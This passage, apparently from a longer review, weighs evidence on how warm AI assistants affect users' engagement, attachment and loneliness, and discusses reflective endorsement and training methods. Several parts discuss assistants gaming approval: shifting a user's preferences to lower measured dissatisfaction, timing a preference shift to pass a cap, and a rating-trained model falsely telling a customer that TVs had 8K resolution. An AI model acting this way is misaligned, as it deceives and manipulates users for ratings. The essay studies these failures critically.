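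The warm settings were not unusual. When Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on the same behavior, the typical 2025 model matched a setting of about 0.28.

The researchers randomized which version of the model each person used, whether they discussed emotional and personal matters or UK policy, and whether the model could use summaries of earlier conversations. A second group of 1,506 people from the same pool had one session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the month-long study or the single session, so comparisons between the two groups are weaker evidence. They also didn't assign anyone to go without AI altogether.

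### The charm faded and the usefulness held

After each conversation, people rated the assistant from 0 to 100. In the first session, they found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions had fallen by 0.17 points a session, while ratings of the cold versions had risen by 0.19. Slightly more than half of the narrowing came from people finding the cold versions more engaging over time.

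A moving reference level would produce both trends, because people stop noticing warmth once they expect it, and formality bothers them less when they are used to it. They could also have started using the rating scale differently, but a second measure makes that less likely. People who discussed emotional topics reported their mood immediately before and after each conversation, which leaves little time for their standards to change. On average, the warm versions improved mood by about 2.5 points more than the cold ones, and the mood benefit of the warm versions also shrank over the month.

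Helpfulness ratings stayed level whether the assistant was warm or cold. The warm versions had never seemed more helpful than the cold ones, so they had no advantage to lose, but people didn't come to take the help for granted either. Ruth might therefore tire of her assistant's jokes while valuing its work on her reports as much as ever. The topic mattered more than warmth, with helpfulness ratings for emotional conversations falling by 0.28 points a session relative to political ones.

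| Average effect over the month | Warm rather than cold assistant | Emotional rather than political topics |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4* | +0.6 |
| Likeable | +5.4* | +2.1* |
| Helpful | +0.2 | −4.3* |
| Felt understood | +10.3* | +3.5* |
| Relied on it | +2.7* | +8.6* |
| Comfortable sharing personal things | +2.5* | +6.7* |
| Intends to seek AI companionship | +5.8* | +7.5* |
| Emotional health (standard deviations) | 0.00 | −0.06* |

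All of these comparisons are randomized. The figures are points on 100-point scales, except in the last row. The row on future companionship shows intentions at the end of the month. An asterisk marks statistical significance at the 5% level.

The effects are modest. If both trends in engagingness continued at the same pace, the warm versions would lose the rest of their lead after about twelve more sessions, though adaptation usually slows down. But a reward model trained on first-session ratings would give warmth almost three times the weight that people gave it by the end of the month.

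The 0.5 warmth setting scored highest for engagement, and people liked the warmest version less. The 0.5 setting also produced the most attachment, so a developer who adjusted warmth to get the best ratings would have ended up close to it. Letting the model remember earlier conversations had no effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful people found it. That fits the five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues, in which repeated use mattered more than personalization.

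### Did people want it more as they liked it less?

Every Friday, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Kirk and colleagues call this separation distress and use it as their measure of wanting when they compare individuals. It was 6 points higher with the warm versions. It also rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster with warmer ones. Over the month, it rose less than 2 points more with the warmest version than with the unaltered model.

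Most of the general rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access for good. The same statement meant something different on the fourth Friday than on the first, so people may have been reacting to the end of the study rather than growing more attached over the month. Early excitement also fades in a good friendship, but people usually come to feel closer. In the study, the sense of being understood fell by 1.7 points a week, and faster with the warm versions.

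Sadness at parting is also an indirect measure of wanting. The trial's closest equivalent to the rats' lever-pressing was a final conversation, which the researchers offered at the end after saying they would shut down the servers. Saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay, and 44% of participants did it. The 0.5 setting drew the most goodbyes, but the warm versions as a group did not differ significantly from the cold ones, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after one session, but that comparison wasn't randomized, and people who sign up for a month of conversations may be keener on chatbots.

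Stated intentions give clearer evidence. Being assigned to a warm version for a month raised people's stated interest in seeking AI companionship in future by almost 6 points, after adjusting for their answers at the start. A single session with a warm version had no significant effect a month later. Nobody checked whether people later acted on what they said.

Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting had gone up or down. Both rose for 45.2% and fell for 18.1%, while 13.8% liked the assistant more but wanted it less. The remaining 23.0% wanted it more but liked it less, which the researchers treat as a signal that dependency is forming.

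The 23% includes everyone whose wanting rose and liking fell, however small the changes were. Wanting rose for 68% of people and liking fell for 41%, so if the two trends had been unrelated, about 28% of people would have shown this worrying combination by chance. The actual figure was lower, so liking and wanting still tended to move together.

The randomized comparison is more informative. For every 23 people given a warm assistant instead of a cold one, about one extra person came to want the assistant more while enjoying it less, which implies shares of roughly 25% and 21%. The effect was larger, at one extra person in 11, when a warm assistant that discussed emotional topics was compared with a cold one that discussed politics. That implies shares of about 27% and 18%. So an assistant's behavior can push some people into this pattern, but most people in the trial didn't respond that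 way.

### Little sign of a lasting gain

Participants answered standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social connection before and after the month. Emotional health was similar with the warm and cold versions, and any difference was unlikely to exceed 0.05 standard deviations. Social health didn't differ significantly either. A developer could therefore make Ruth's assistant warmer and raise her ratings without measurably improving her wellbeing.

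This result compares one kind of assistant with another, so it can't show whether either was better than no assistant. People who talked to the model only once offer a rough comparison. After a month of emotional conversations, people were in about the same emotional health as that group, while those who had spent the month debating policy were in better emotional health. The reported benefit is 0.09 standard deviations, but its range of 0.08 to 0.25 isn't centered on 0.09, so one of the figures is probably a misprint. People willing to debate policy with a chatbot for a month may also have been doing better anyway.

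The UK advice trial by Luettgau and colleagues found a similar lack of lasting benefit after one conversation. Chatting about hobbies gave people a small lift, but two to three weeks later their wellbeing was roughly back where it had started. People who said they had followed the chatbot's advice improved more than those who hadn't, but this was also true in the hobby group, where about 60% also reported following some advice. People who are ready to change something may both follow suggestions and feel better, whatever the suggestion is, so the difference may not show that the advice worked.

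The studies with the most favorable results mostly measured people soon after they talked to the chatbot. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues ran several experiments with companion chatbots. According to Knowledge at Wharton's summary of the experiments, 15 minutes with a friendly, empathetic chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person. A chatbot instructed to be useless had no effect, so the relief didn't come merely from taking part in a study. People also felt less lonely when they talked to the friendly chatbot every day for a week. This is good evidence that an assistant can relieve loneliness in the short term, but a week is too short to show whether the relief lasts once people adapt to the chatbot.

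A two-week trial with students suggests that daily chats with an assistant may do little to reduce loneliness. Each day, students texted a supportive chatbot, texted another student they didn't know, or wrote in a journal. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), the chatbot eased negative mood, but only the students who had texted a person were less lonely at the end, even though the chatbot had expressed more empathy than the human partners. The researchers suspect that people also need the chance to look after someone else. Ruth's assistant can't give her that chance because it never needs anything from her. Students who had texted a person were also more likely to continue after the trial than those who had texted the chatbot, which is some evidence against a strong pull toward the chatbot.

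PsyPost's *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness* points out two limits of the trial. The human pairs had met briefly in the laboratory first, which may have given them a head start. Few of the students were very lonely to begin with, so there was little room for the chatbot to reduce their loneliness.

The best evidence for a lasting benefit comes from an app with a narrower purpose. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a six-week trial in which researchers randomly assigned 486 US college students either to use Flourish, a wellbeing app with an AI coach, at least twice a week or to go without it. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that a six-week study of this kind improved students' emotional and general wellbeing compared with those who didn't get the app. Like apps built for engagement, Flourish awards badges and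 tracks streaks, but its coach urges users to act in their own lives and spend time with other people. The comparison group got nothing new, so some of the benefit may have come from students expecting the app to help. Even so, the result is evidence that talking to an AI can help for longer than the conversation lasts.

### Time and questions taken from other people

The best evidence of displacement is still the two-week deactivation trial by Zhao and colleagues, because it took assistants away from people who already used them. Participants became slightly less lonely without AI, even though only 3.2% of the conversations they shared were about relationships or personal reflection. The difference in daily social contact between the two-week and one-day groups widened during the trial, and the time people spent working did not change significantly.

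After people gave up the assistant, loneliness fell more among those who had held their accounts longer than among newer users, but daily use made no difference. If the assistant reduced company by using up hours, the heaviest daily users should have benefited most. One explanation for the effect of account age is that the assistant gradually takes over small requests for help. Asking it how to format a table may take only a minute, but asking a colleague might have led to lunch. In their written answers, 7.7% of the two-week group mentioned turning to people instead of AI. About 42% said their social lives had improved, and a similar share had noticed little or no change.

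Two weeks after the trial, the loneliness gap had grown from 0.10 to 0.16 standard deviations. Yet among people who shared their usage data, the two groups no longer differed significantly in how much they used ChatGPT. If assistants steadily displace company, loneliness should have begun to return once people went back to using them. Perhaps people kept up the contacts they had revived. The 442 people who answered this last survey may also have differed from the 183 who didn't. The two-week group also felt more competent and more in control of their lives in this survey, though they hadn't at the end of the trial.

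Another weakness is that dropout was uneven, with about 86% of the two-week group finishing the main trial compared with 74% of the one-day group. Pay may be part of the reason, since the two-week group could earn an $80 bonus for staying away from AI and the one-day group less than $6. The researchers got similar estimates after adjusting for who had dropped out. But participants also knew how long they had given up AI, and people who give something up may expect to feel better for it.

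Cause and effect are harder to separate in observational studies, because lonely people may be more likely to turn to chatbots. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries for a year. When people increased their social use of chatbots, they later scored higher on a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use didn't significantly predict a loss of connection. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution. The mixed results fit a loop in which loneliness leads to chatbot use and chatbot use adds a little to loneliness, but the evidence for the second effect comes from one survey question.

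The same problem affects research on people who use chatbots as companions. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026) surveyed 1,131 Character.AI users. People whose main reason for using it was companionship had clearly lower wellbeing, especially if they used it intensively or told the chatbot a lot about themselves. But intensive use in general went with higher wellbeing. So Ruth's reasons for using her assistant may be a better sign of how she is doing than the hours she spends with it. Only 11.8% of users named companionship as their main reason, but 51% used words such as "friend" or "partner" to describe their chatbot, so asking people why they use one would miss many of these relationships.

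Stanford University (2026) summarized the study as finding that users with few offline contacts felt lonelier after seeking emotional support from chatbots, but the survey can't show that order of events. People with smaller social networks were more likely to use chatbots for companionship and had lower wellbeing, but the researchers found no evidence that companionship use changed the link between network size and wellbeing. Their measure of wellbeing included loneliness, social support and belonging, so people with few friends would tend to score lower whether or not they used a chatbot.

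The one-year follow-up by Zhang and colleagues linked chatbot use to lower wellbeing, mainly through less time with people. HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes Finnish-led research covering two years, which found that companions gave short-term comfort but could draw users away from important relationships. None of these studies assigned people to use a companion, so something else may have lowered their wellbeing. A failing marriage, for example, might lead someone to download a companion, see less of their friends and feel worse.

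### Harm from the conversations themselves

A French trial avoids that problem and has produced the most worrying result so far. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked a randomly chosen group of adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. The others carried on as usual. People in the conversation group became lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed in mood, and they ate more dinners alone. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that 12,365 people took part and that those in the AI group enjoyed the conversations. A company that asked them for a rating after each chat would therefore have missed the decline in their well-being.

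The trial's size makes the finding credible, but with about 6,000 people in each group, even a difference of roughly 0.04 standard deviations would be statistically significant. The effects the researchers call "consistently adverse" could still be too small for most users to notice.

One conversation a day needn't take up much of an evening, so displacement may not explain the extra dinners eaten alone, though they look like it. Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that a conversation might reinforce grievances or keep someone dwelling on a problem, and leave them less inclined to call a friend. In that case, the conversation would cause the harm directly, and the loss of company would be a result. Thinking about personal problems every day may also lower people's mood with or without an AI. A third group that wrote about the same problems in a diary would have helped to separate these explanations.

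The four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues offers partial support. People assigned to discuss emotional topics ended up with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than people assigned to discuss politics. But they were no worse off than people who had talked to the model only once, which the researchers take as a sign of a missed benefit rather than direct harm. The French trial deserves more weight on whether personal conversations are worse than none, because it randomized that comparison. Participants in both trials had conversations because they were asked to, whereas Ruth talks to her assistant when she wants company and may stop on evenings when it isn't helping.

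It is harder to tell how the amount of use affects people. In the 28-day ChatGPT trial that shifted people's preferences toward AI, which OpenAI ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, people who used ChatGPT more each day ended the month lonelier and socialized less. The researchers randomized the topic and whether people typed or spoke, but participants decided how long to talk, and some probably talked longer because they were already lonely.

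Trials may also understate direct harm because researchers have to protect participants. In the UK advice trial, another model screened GPT-4o's replies and replaced any it judged harmful. Without that filter, about 1% of participants would have seen at least one potentially harmful reply. Kirk and colleagues gave participants a button for ending a conversation and reporting harm, and monitored their welfare throughout. They also note that reports of mental health crises among users suggest assistants could seriously harm vulnerable people, which a trial on the general population is poorly suited to detect.

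Some researchers describe the harm as addiction, but they don't agree on how to measure it. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found that many scales of "AI dependence" are adapted from scales for social media, smartphones or the internet. Others measure symptoms such as craving and withdrawal in ways that may mix up emotional and practical dependence. Another review, *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, describes people who feel incomplete when they can't reach an AI system, which some of the research it covers treats as a sign of an emotional bond. But someone with a report due in an hour would be anxious if the service failed, even if they felt nothing for the assistant, much as they would be if their laptop broke.

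Critics of the diagnosis add that there is little evidence of chatbot users being harmed in the way addicts are. The 23% who wanted the assistant more while liking it less aren't such evidence, because the trial grouped them by how their feelings changed over four weeks and didn't measure whether they had tried to stop or had neglected anything else. To call Ruth addicted, a researcher would need to know whether she has tried and failed to cut down, and what she has given up for her evenings with the assistant.

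## Reflective endorsement as the target

Someone who keeps trying and failing to use an assistant less wants to use it but doesn't approve of that desire, and a log of her visits shows only the desire. An assistant that aimed for reflective endorsement would go by what she approves of instead. But her approval can mean at least four different judgments, depending on when she makes them and how much she knows.

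### One request, four judgments

One night, Ruth asks her assistant whether her friend Maya is angry with her, because Maya hasn't answered a message for four days. Ruth wants to hear that Maya is probably busy. But in January she had told the assistant not to guess what other people think of her, because she knew she would keep asking. Three weeks after the conversation, she and Maya have drifted further apart, and Ruth wishes the assistant had told her to call Maya that night. At the time, Maya's mother was in the hospital and Maya wanted to be alone for a while. If Ruth had known this and felt calm, she would have wanted help writing a short, kind note that didn't ask for a reply.

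Ruth's wish at the time supports reassurance, her earlier commitment supports refusing to guess, her later judgment supports a phone call, and her informed judgment supports the note. Only the informed judgment is reflective endorsement in the full sense. A developer can record the other three, but each can go wrong. The delay gave Ruth time to think, but she still didn't know about the hospital, so she regretted not making a call that Maya wouldn't have welcomed. The assistant didn't know about the hospital either, so a fair test of its reply would be whether Ruth would approve of it after careful thought, given what the assistant could have found out.

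### Approving of one's own desires

In 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that persons differ from other creatures because they have desires about their desires. Ruth's desire to chat tonight is first-order, and a wish not to have that desire is second-order. *Frankfurt II*, a set of lecture notes on the theory, compares two drug addicts. The unwilling addict craves the drug but doesn't want to act on the craving. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, may have conflicting desires but doesn't care which one prevails. Frankfurt counts only the unwilling addict as a person, a distinction *Frankfurt II* describes as a little arbitrary.

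Ruth could be glad of her evening habit, be trying to resist it, or never have thought about it, and her log might look the same in each case. To find out, a developer has to ask her not only whether she enjoyed the most recent evening, but also whether she wants to be someone who spends her evenings this way.

It is less clear why her second-order desire should be decisive, since she could have a further desire about that one, and so on. Scanlon observes that Frankfurt, in his later articles, asks whether a person identifies wholeheartedly with some of her higher-order desires rather than others. Wholehearted identification may end the regress, but a hypnotist could implant both a desire and wholehearted approval of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes autonomy as living by motives that are one's own and not the product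 of manipulation, which adds a condition about where the approval came from. An assistant that talks to Ruth every evening for a year might have some of the hypnotist's influence without anyone intending it.

### The fully informed advisor

Peter Railton took a different approach in *Moral Realism* (1986). Suppose Ruth-Plus is a version of Ruth with complete and vivid knowledge of herself and her situation, and flawless reasoning about how to reach her goals. What is good for Ruth is, roughly, what Ruth-Plus would want herself to want if she were about to step into Ruth's place. What Ruth-Plus wants for herself now could be the wrong guide, because the two have different needs. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of someone who wants to see a film and would benefit from looking up the times. Her fully informed self already knows them,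 so she has no wish to look.

Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveler who feels ill abroad and craves a glass of milk. He doesn't realize that he is dehydrated and that milk would make it worse. Lonnie-Plus, the fully informed version of him, would want him to want clear fluids, even knowing how unappealing he would find them. This case is easy because Lonnie lacks only one fact, and his aim of feeling better never changes.

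Ruth's case is harder because an assistant can change the facts that determine what is good for her. In Railton's account, these are the facts behind her advisor's wishes, rather than the wishes themselves. They include her tastes, her circumstances and the new tastes she could acquire. If a year of evenings with the assistant has left her ill at ease in company, her advisor, Ruth-Plus, might sincerely recommend another evening with it. More information wouldn't help, because Ruth-Plus wouldn't be mistaken. Railton ties a person's interests to the facts at a given time, and leaves aside the issues that arise when those interests change.

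He also warns that measuring interests can disturb them, because giving people new information, or just getting them to reflect, can change the preferences a researcher hoped to observe. A user who has never thought about her habit may form an opinion of it to answer the survey.

### Objections to idealized selves

Sobel (1994) called this whole approach unworkable in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*. The LessWrong post sets out his four objections. One is that the advisor's outlook changes as Ruth's does, so January's Ruth-Plus may disagree with December's.

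Two more objections concern how the advisor could learn enough. Sobel thinks that some lives can be judged only from the inside, and that living one may spoil a person's ability to experience another without bias. The advisor would therefore have to live each life, forget it, live the next, and finally recover all the memories at once. By then, her outlook might have changed so much since she lived each life that she could no longer judge it properly. The process might also drive her mad.

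His last objection is that an advisor accustomed to a perfect existence might think ordinary Ruth would be better off dead, much as people may misjudge life after a severe brain injury by comparing it with life before. This is a form of adaptation, since the advisor's reference level has risen so far that everything in Ruth's life falls short of it.

In a 1995 paper reviewed by Norlin (1995), Connie Rosati doubts that people would care what such an advisor wanted. For example, a woman who bluntly points out her friends' faults may lack empathy. An advisor who fully understood her situation would feel the friends' hurt, but the woman might not care what the advisor wanted as a result. Rosati also argues that an advisor able to appreciate both a sympathetic life and an obtuse one would no longer have a personality that could prefer either. Norlin replies that Rosati hasn't shown that such an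 advisor is impossible. A more modest standard, such as what a person would want if she knew everything she is capable of knowing, might also withstand Rosati's objections.

These objections do the most damage to theories that define what is good for people, whereas a developer only needs a better guide than thumbs-ups. *Against Utilitarianism*, an outline of Sobel's argument and the replies to it, points out that Sobel requires a judge who never errs, and that any moral system might fail this test. The other LessWrong post suggests simulating several versions of a person and letting them vote and bargain like a parliament. That would settle disagreements between the January and December selves, but someone still has to decide which selves to include. A comment under the post shows why that decision calls for caution. Its writer expects that a heroin-addicted version of himself would strongly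 favor heroin, but doesn't regard that as a reason to give him any.

David Enoch asked why anyone who thinks value depends on desire should idealize desires. Checking a watch's battery makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch. But if Ruth's desires make things good for her, they don't seem capable of being mistaken. In *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), Sobel defends idealizing against this challenge, despite his earlier attack on full information. He compares it to an ice cream test in which people cleanse their palates between flavors. This makes sure that they respond to what each flavor is really like, without assuming that a correct favorite exists. On this reasoning, an assistant can help Ruth by correcting her understanding of her options, but has no similar justification for changing what she cares about.

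### Choices that change the chooser

Even a well-informed person can't always imagine what an option would be like. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul imagines someone offered the chance to become a vampire. This person can't know what being a vampire is like until she becomes one, and by then she will have a vampire's values. Her friends who have become vampires all recommend it, but the change also shaped their opinion of it. Paul thinks having a first child can be similar. She suggests that people facing such choices ask whether they want to discover who they will become, since they can't predict how much they will enjoy the result.

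Getting an assistant is much less drastic, since Ruth can try it for a week and each step is small. But small steps also make it easy for her never to consider the choice as a whole.

Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), proposes that a person decide by a weighted average of what her past, present and future selves value. In an invented example, Ruth is choosing between a year of nightly conversations with an AI assistant and a year of using it only for work. In January, she rates the conversational year 3 out of 10 and the working year 7. In December, she would rate the conversational year 9 if she had lived through it, or the working year 7 if she had lived through that instead. With equal weights, the conversational year averages 6 and the working year 7. The conversational year scores higher only if she gives her December rating more than two thirds of the weight.

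Equal weights also limit how much a system could raise the average by changing her. Even if it raised December's rating to 10, the average would reach only 6.5. But the same rule could block a welcome change, such as learning to love a kind of writing she disliked in January. Choosing the weights is still a moral decision, and the calculation also assumes that a point means the same to both selves, as in the model where a recommender converts Bob to conspiracy theories.

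*Well-Being and Changing Preferences* rejects this use of January's rating. It argues that how good a life is for you depends on how you feel about it while leading it, and that how you would have felt about a life you never led is irrelevant. By that standard, the conversational year is better, by 9 to 7, and the developer has a reason to turn Ruth into someone who loves it.

### When the system produces the approval

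*Constructive Alignment* turns reflective endorsement into a formal condition. A system may follow a policy only if the person, looking back from the end of the period, is not too dissatisfied with the whole course of events:

*D*(*τ*; *θ*<sub>T</sub>) < *ε*

Here *τ* is everything that happened, *θ*<sub>T</sub> is the person's preferences at the end, *D* measures her dissatisfaction, and *ε* is the most dissatisfaction the designers will tolerate. The weakness is that the assistant can lower *D* by changing *θ*<sub>T</sub> until Ruth approves of the year she had, instead of giving her a better year. The final-reward objective, which scores every step by the person's final judgment, fails for the same reason.

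The paper therefore adds other conditions. One limits how far the system can move her preferences from where they would have been under a baseline, such as minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor. It caps both the distance at each point in time and the sum of the distances over the whole period.

Suppose the preference is how many evenings a week Ruth wants to spend with the assistant. The baseline is 2, the designers measure monthly, and they set the cap at 2 and the total at 6. An assistant that raises the number to 3 in January and holds it there for twelve months accumulates 12 points and fails. Another keeps the number at 2 for nine months and then raises it to 4 for the last three. It accumulates exactly 6 points and passes, although the shift is twice as large and comes just before she gives her final judgment. The cap permits this sudden jump because it limits how far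 the preference moves from the baseline, although the paper presents it as a limit on speed. Limiting the change from one month to the next would prevent the jump.

Another condition is that the system must not, on average, increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences. This would rule out winning approval by lying, but it wouldn't stop an assistant from winning Ruth over with warmth, since she can become attached without believing anything false. *Constructive Alignment* leaves the tolerances and the choice of baseline open, and accepts that a baseline of not intervening is inadequate when someone is already on a harmful path, such as addiction.

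### Three possible repairs

A developer could ask for approval before the influence begins. In January, Ruth might agree that the assistant may push her to draft more of her own reports but may not try to replace her friends. She would be judging by preferences the assistant hasn't yet influenced. Advance approval works best for changes she can describe beforehand and badly for the kind Paul discusses. It can also hold Ruth to wishes she would have outgrown. Asking again every few months would keep the agreement current, but each renewal would come from someone the assistant had influenced for longer.

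Another fix is to tell users how the assistant behaved and ask whether they still approve. Suppose an audit finds that the assistant was warmer on evenings when Ruth had turned down an invitation. Someone could tell her this and ask whether she is still glad of those evenings. Her approval should disappear if it depended on not knowing. If she still approves, that is better evidence than a high rating alone, though a very attached user may forgive almost anything. An outsider should write the explanation, because the assistant could describe its own conduct in whatever way earned the most approval.

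Researchers could also compare users with people who haven't been exposed to the influence, by randomly assigning people to a warm or a plain assistant and asking both groups what they think of a year like Ruth's. Say that 85% of the warm group approve and 40% of the plain group do. The gap shows that the warm version changed people's judgments, but not whether it misled them or taught them something true. To find out which, researchers could tell the plain group what the warm group had found out, including how that group's moods and friendships fared, and see how much the gap narrowed.

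A long break gives Ruth a rougher version of this comparison. For example, most of the people paid to leave Facebook said afterward that it had been good for them. But a break also influences people's judgment, and they may want to feel that their sacrifice was worthwhile.

An assistant could pass any one of these tests by manipulation or luck. Passing all of them would be harder, because the assistant would need approval from Ruth as she was in January, from Ruth when she knows how it influenced her, and from people it never influenced.

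### Ratings that wait for the outcome

Researchers have begun to build delayed ratings into training. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) note in *RLHS* that a person who rates advice immediately has to predict how it will turn out. The advice can influence that prediction, so training on such ratings rewards an assistant for making people too optimistic. They instead show the rater what happened next before asking for the rating.

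Liang and colleagues had a language model simulate outcomes, because waiting for real ones would be slow and could hurt people. The simulator doesn't need to see the conversation. A misleading sales pitch can change what a customer buys without changing how well the simulated product works. The researchers argue that the method can reduce misalignment even if the simulator is sometimes wrong, because the assistant gains nothing by distorting the outcome.

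They tested it on chatbots that advised people about shopping, restaurants and university courses. Another language model played the customers and raters, producing 10,000 training comparisons for each task. In the shopping task, buying nothing scored 0, and a purchase that didn't meet the customer's requirement scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the lowest price of any suitable item divided by the price paid, so paying $800 when a suitable item was available for $600 scored 0.75. As one model trained on immediate ratings, its satisfaction scores rose while the customers' true scores fell below zero. In one exchange, the model trained on immediate ratings claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution a customer needed, when neither did. A model trained on hindsight ratings told the customer that none of the options had it.

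The researchers then recruited 200 people online. Each had a requirement to meet, questioned one of two chatbots, and decided whether to buy an item. Everyone rated the chatbot before buyers learned whether the item was suitable, and again afterward. Buyers could then return the item.

| Outcome | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
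| Rating afterward (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots were indistinguishable by immediate ratings, but one additional fact made the difference between them obvious. The model that learned from hindsight in the shopping task also did better on general tests for made-up facts and flattery, so the benefit extended beyond shopping.

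The study's "hindsight" came within the same session, and the purchases were imaginary. More importantly, the customer's requirement never changed. Someone who needs an 8K television on Monday still needs one when it arrives, so she can reliably judge whether the advice was good. Ruth's friendships have no such fixed requirement, and the assistant may have changed what she looks for in a friend. Hindsight corrects approval based on a wrong forecast, but not approval from someone whose standards the assistant has shifted.

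Real delays also cause practical problems. Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2024), in *Positive AI*, point out that wellbeing changes slowly while developers optimize AI systems in fast cycles. If Ruth answers a survey after eight weeks and the developer updates the model every four, her answer describes a model that is no longer in use. She is also summing up hundreds of replies, and users who left because they were unhappy may not answer.

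### An opt-in mode for long-term wellbeing

Anderson and colleagues propose that companies offer at least one widely available mode aimed at wellbeing over weeks or longer. They would keep ordinary preference training for tasks such as coding and summarizing. In the new mode, developers would judge whole conversations, or series of them, by later outcomes, including whether people regret a decision, see their situation more clearly, or make progress toward their goals.

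They describe three kinds of training signal. The cheapest one scores single replies for qualities that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as inviting Ruth to consider Maya's point of view, or comforting her without agreeing that Maya is at fault. Researchers would still have to check whether these qualities lead to better outcomes.

A more expensive option is a model that predicts how a conversation will eventually turn out from its first few turns. The system could then earn a reward for each turn:

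reward for a turn = predicted outcome after it − predicted outcome before it

If the prediction starts at 0.4 and moves to 0.6, 0.5 and 0.8, the rewards are +0.2, −0.1 and +0.3. They add up to 0.4, the total improvement, as they would for any other path from 0.4 to 0.8. The assistant gets immediate feedback and can't raise its total by making Ruth worse and then better again. As Anderson and colleagues note, these rewards help identify which turns mattered, but somebody still has to define a good outcome.

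For the most resource-intensive signal, developers compare entire series of conversations and favor those that end with less regret or greater clarity over those that end with "I wish I'd seen it sooner." This spares them from working out which reply deserves the credit, but they have to collect reports over time.

The signals that are harder to collect follow Ruth's own experience more closely, so they are more vulnerable to approval that the assistant itself has manufactured. If the assistant has changed what she regrets, the prediction model will learn to treat such changes as success. Scoring individual replies depends less on her reports and more on psychologists' opinions, so it can be criticized for imposing values on her.

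Users would also pick the assistant's role. A concierge does what Ruth asks, a collaborator thinks a problem through with her, and a coach challenges her. When the coach disagreed, it would briefly explain why, citing her stated goals or the evidence, and she could overrule it. It would also watch for patterns such as repeated requests for reassurance, lost sleep, or relying on it for ordinary decisions. If Ruth kept asking about Maya, it could point this out and ask whether she wanted a different kind of help before suggesting she talk to someone else.

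Anderson and colleagues want developers to consider other people as well, which Ruth's endorsement alone would not do. Even after long reflection, she might approve of an assistant that had taken her side in every quarrel with Maya.

### Paternalism, privacy and the default

Critics worry that a wellbeing mode would be paternalistic, interfering with users' choices for their own good. They worry that it would build contested values into an assistant and turn coaching into pressure. Anderson and colleagues answer that users would choose the mode, see the reasons for any challenge, and be able to switch it off. They concede that defaults, labels and layout could still steer people, and want auditors to examine these too.

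The comparison with parents, mentors and therapists makes the worry more serious. Parents have authority over children that no company has over Ruth, and therapists answer to professional bodies. A company also profits from her continued use, so its claim to know what she would want if better informed deserves more suspicion than a friend's would. The objection is much weaker when the assistant is holding Ruth to her own request. If she asked it in January to refuse late-night reassurance, a refusal in March at least carries out one of her own decisions.

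An off switch then creates a difficulty, because Ruth can cancel at midnight, when she wants reassurance, what she arranged in January. A day's delay before the change took effect would give some weight to both preferences. She might not mind the delay, since many people in the digital addiction experiment chose limits on their own future screen time. She would still need a way to cancel at once if the coach was wrong or upsetting.

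Critics also argue that ordinary preference training is the right default, because most users would find a coach intrusive or moralizing. To accommodate them, the proposal keeps that default and makes the coach optional. This makes the proposal politically easy but may limit its reach, because few people turn on an option themselves, as Meta found with the option to hide like counts. The people who choose a coach may also be those who need one least.

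One objection is that long-term outcomes are noisy and that collecting them invites surveillance. Anderson and colleagues want follow-ups to be voluntary and to collect as little as possible, and they point out that companies already optimize for engagement and retention without outside checks. This defense works well for a short survey every few weeks but less well for a coach that watches for lost sleep and trouble at work, because the coach would need intimate records of Ruth's life. Keeping those records on her device and sending the company only her survey answers would reduce the risk.

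A final objection is that companies could get the same result through instructions and interface design, without retraining the model. Anderson and colleagues reply that training a model to please will continue to undermine such additions. Tests from the four-week trial of warm and cold assistants offer some support, since simulated users could easily get a model to drop a written instruction about its style. But design changes are cheaper and easier to reverse than retraining, which makes them a sensible way to find out whether people want a coach before anyone trains one.

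### Whether endorsement adapts

The judgments a developer can collect from Ruth also adapt, though probably more slowly than her mood, judging by the Swedish lottery winners. Suppose the assistant makes Ruth's evenings 3 points better than she expects. If her expectations close half the gap each evening, almost none of the improvement remains after a week. If the standard she uses for her considered judgments closes a tenth of the gap each month, about 0.85 points remain after a year. A system that maximized yearly endorsement could therefore still gain by spreading its improvements over several years.

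The commitment Ruth wrote in January stays fixed, but it becomes a poorer guide as she learns things and her life changes. Her informed judgment has an important advantage, because if she understood adaptation, she wouldn't mistake faded pleasure for lost benefit. She could value help with her reports long after it had stopped delighting her. But she would still be judging with whatever tastes she had by then. Her endorsement would therefore still adapt, only more slowly, which would make it harder for her to notice that her standards had changed.

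## Users' capabilities as the target

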